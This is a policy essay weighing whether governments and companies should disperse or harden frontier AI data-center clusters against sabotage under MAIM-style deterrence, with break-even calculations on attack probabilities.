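An agreement to keep AI clusters concentrated would be hard to verify because companies already split training across sites to get more electricity. A rival looking at four American sites joined by fiber could not tell whether their owner wanted more electricity or protection from attack. Satellite images can show how many buildings there are, but not whether the chips in them are working on one model, so the agreement would need inspectors with access to the network. It would also stop companies from using some of the cheapest power available.

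Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, and that defending them would slow a state down in the race. They add that a state that hardened its projects anyway would confirm its rivals' suspicions. These are strong objections to bunkers but weaker objections to dispersal on the surface. Extra fiber adds only about 1 percent to the cost of a gigawatt cluster, and if waiting time adds another 5 percent, many governments would accept that to remove a rival's power to block their projects.

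*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM's deterrence by sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but that better algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually make very large data centers unnecessary. The paper also warns that if a state concealed its work, a rival might wrongly conclude that the crucial training run was in a particular building and fire missiles at it. Dispersal could increase this risk, because an attacker would have more buildings to suspect and less confidence about any of them.

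Leaders also might not carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation, and that most past sabotage happened during wars. It also raises the question of whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly. The Allied bombing of German oil plants suggests that it would have to, because the Leuna plant was partly running again within days or weeks of most early raids. A state willing to strike a nuclear-armed rival once might not risk doing so every month, and each additional site would give the defender more time between attacks.

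In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to discourage an attack by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening its clusters and adding spare capacity. He thinks Cold War stability came from each side's ability to survive a first strike, so vulnerable AI projects would make war more likely. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI resilient, so that the country can avoid disaster however the technology develops.

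Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, American computing as a whole is already dispersed enough to survive a conventional attack. But Hendrycks and his coauthors are concerned with stopping the leading project, which might occupy only one or two sites. Both claims can be true, because a conventional attack could set back one company by months while leaving most of the country's AI computing intact.

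### How likely is an attack?

Few analysts have quantified the threat. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force, which implies a 42 percent chance of such an attack overall. He gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, so the chance that the whole MAIM process works is about 25 percent.

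The break-even calculation requires a yearly risk, and Delaney does not say how many years his 42 percent covers. If the risk is constant, it is about 5 percent a year over ten years, 10 percent over five, and 24 percent over two. If one site is hit and dispersal reduces efficiency by 10 percent, dispersal would only just break even in the two-year case. In the five-year case, it would have to reduce output by less than about 4 percent to be worthwhile.

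Even these figures probably overstate the case for dispersal. Delaney's 42 percent includes cyberattacks, which he considers much more likely than missile strikes, and an intruder who breaks into a network may be able to disrupt all five sites from one place. His numbers are also one researcher's judgment about something that has never happened. They are most useful for showing how concentrated in time the danger would have to be to justify dispersal.

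The risk of attack would probably change from year to year. Delaney notes that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. For example, a government might face a 1 percent chance of attack in most years and a 40 percent chance in the year of such a war. Japan's engine makers had no time to prepare their new sites once the bombing began, and a government that waited until war broke out would find it just as hard to build new clusters in time.

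### Defending clusters where they stand

Vogt and Kollars emphasize defense more than moving sites. They note that most American and Chinese data centers are inside national borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge campuses, they want military planners to work out how to protect those campuses from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. This is a reasonable priority for a continental power. Iran's drones only had to cross the Gulf, while a Chinese attack on Texas would need long-range missiles or agents inside the country.

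It is less clear whether defense would be enough. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or damage to the power supply outside the fence. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that an air defense unit has far more to cover at a modern campus than at a data center of about 100,000 square feet, the historical average.

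Hardening can still be better than dispersal when attacks are unlikely. Consultants estimate that hardening in the Gulf costs up to 5 percent of construction costs, which would be about 2 percent of the cost of a gigawatt cluster, including the chips. Suppose that this money would otherwise buy 2 percent more computing, and that hardening halves the loss from an attack. The hardened cluster then averages 98 − 24.5*p* units a year, where *p* is the chance of an attack. It outperforms the unprotected cluster if *p* is above about 8 percent. Five dispersed sites, of which the attacker can hit one, outperform the hardened cluster only if *p* is above about 52 percent.

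That result depends heavily on the assumption that hardening halves the loss, for which there is little evidence. If hardening reduced the loss by only a tenth, it would be worth buying only once the chance of attack reached about 34 percent, and dispersal would already be the better choice from 24 percent. Ordinary protective measures would probably work better against a few small drones than against ballistic missiles.

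The American Security Project asks Congress to make AI data centers a 17th critical infrastructure sector and set minimum security standards for them. It also calls for an additional $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, and at least $500 billion for more AI computing. For the most important systems, it favors complete duplicates, some hundreds of miles away. The five sites in the break-even calculation all operate every day, whereas an idle duplicate doubles the cost. That expense may be acceptable for a program that dispatches ambulances, but few companies would keep a second gigawatt cluster idle in case they lost the first.

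Others worry more about having enough computing. David Deptula, a retired American air force general, warned in May that a shortage could be "catastrophic" in a war (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). His argument can support either concentrating clusters or dispersing them, because splitting a cluster reduces the supply of computing every year, but losing a concentrated one could cause the shortage he fears.

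Jabbour worries that governments will disperse computing over too small an area. After the strikes in the Gulf, an Emirati insurance platform needed official approval to move its work abroad because the law required its data to stay in the country. He proposes emergency rules that would let companies send data across borders during a crisis. These would help small states most, because the United States and China have enough territory to put backups thousands of kilometers apart without crossing a border.

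### What each government is likely to do

Under the logic of MAIM, the leading country is the likelier target because its rivals fear being left behind. In early 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If the American lead persists, the United States has the stronger reason to disperse, but it leaves the decision to companies that would bear the cost. China could order its companies to disperse, but it has less reason to while it trails, and losing 10 percent of a smaller supply of chips would make it harder to catch up.

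Neither government is therefore likely to break up its largest clusters for protection alone while it is at peace. A 24 percent yearly risk of attack is very high for the territory of a nuclear power, and even the 12 percent threshold for a split that sacrifices less efficiency is probably well above the present danger. But a company that needs several sites for their electricity anyway has already accepted the lower efficiency, and protecting itself against the loss of one site requires little more. It would need up-to-date copies of the run at each site and regular drills in continuing without one of them.

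Encouraging this would cost governments less than paying for new campuses. Washington might require it of companies that sell AI to the armed forces, or offer faster grid connections to sites far from a company's existing ones. Beijing could set similar conditions in its national computing program and direct some of the new capacity away from Inner Mongolia. After an attack, a company with dispersed chips could restart a training run on the remaining ones within hours or days, though at reduced speed, while the owner of a single cluster would have to wait for repairs or find another cluster.
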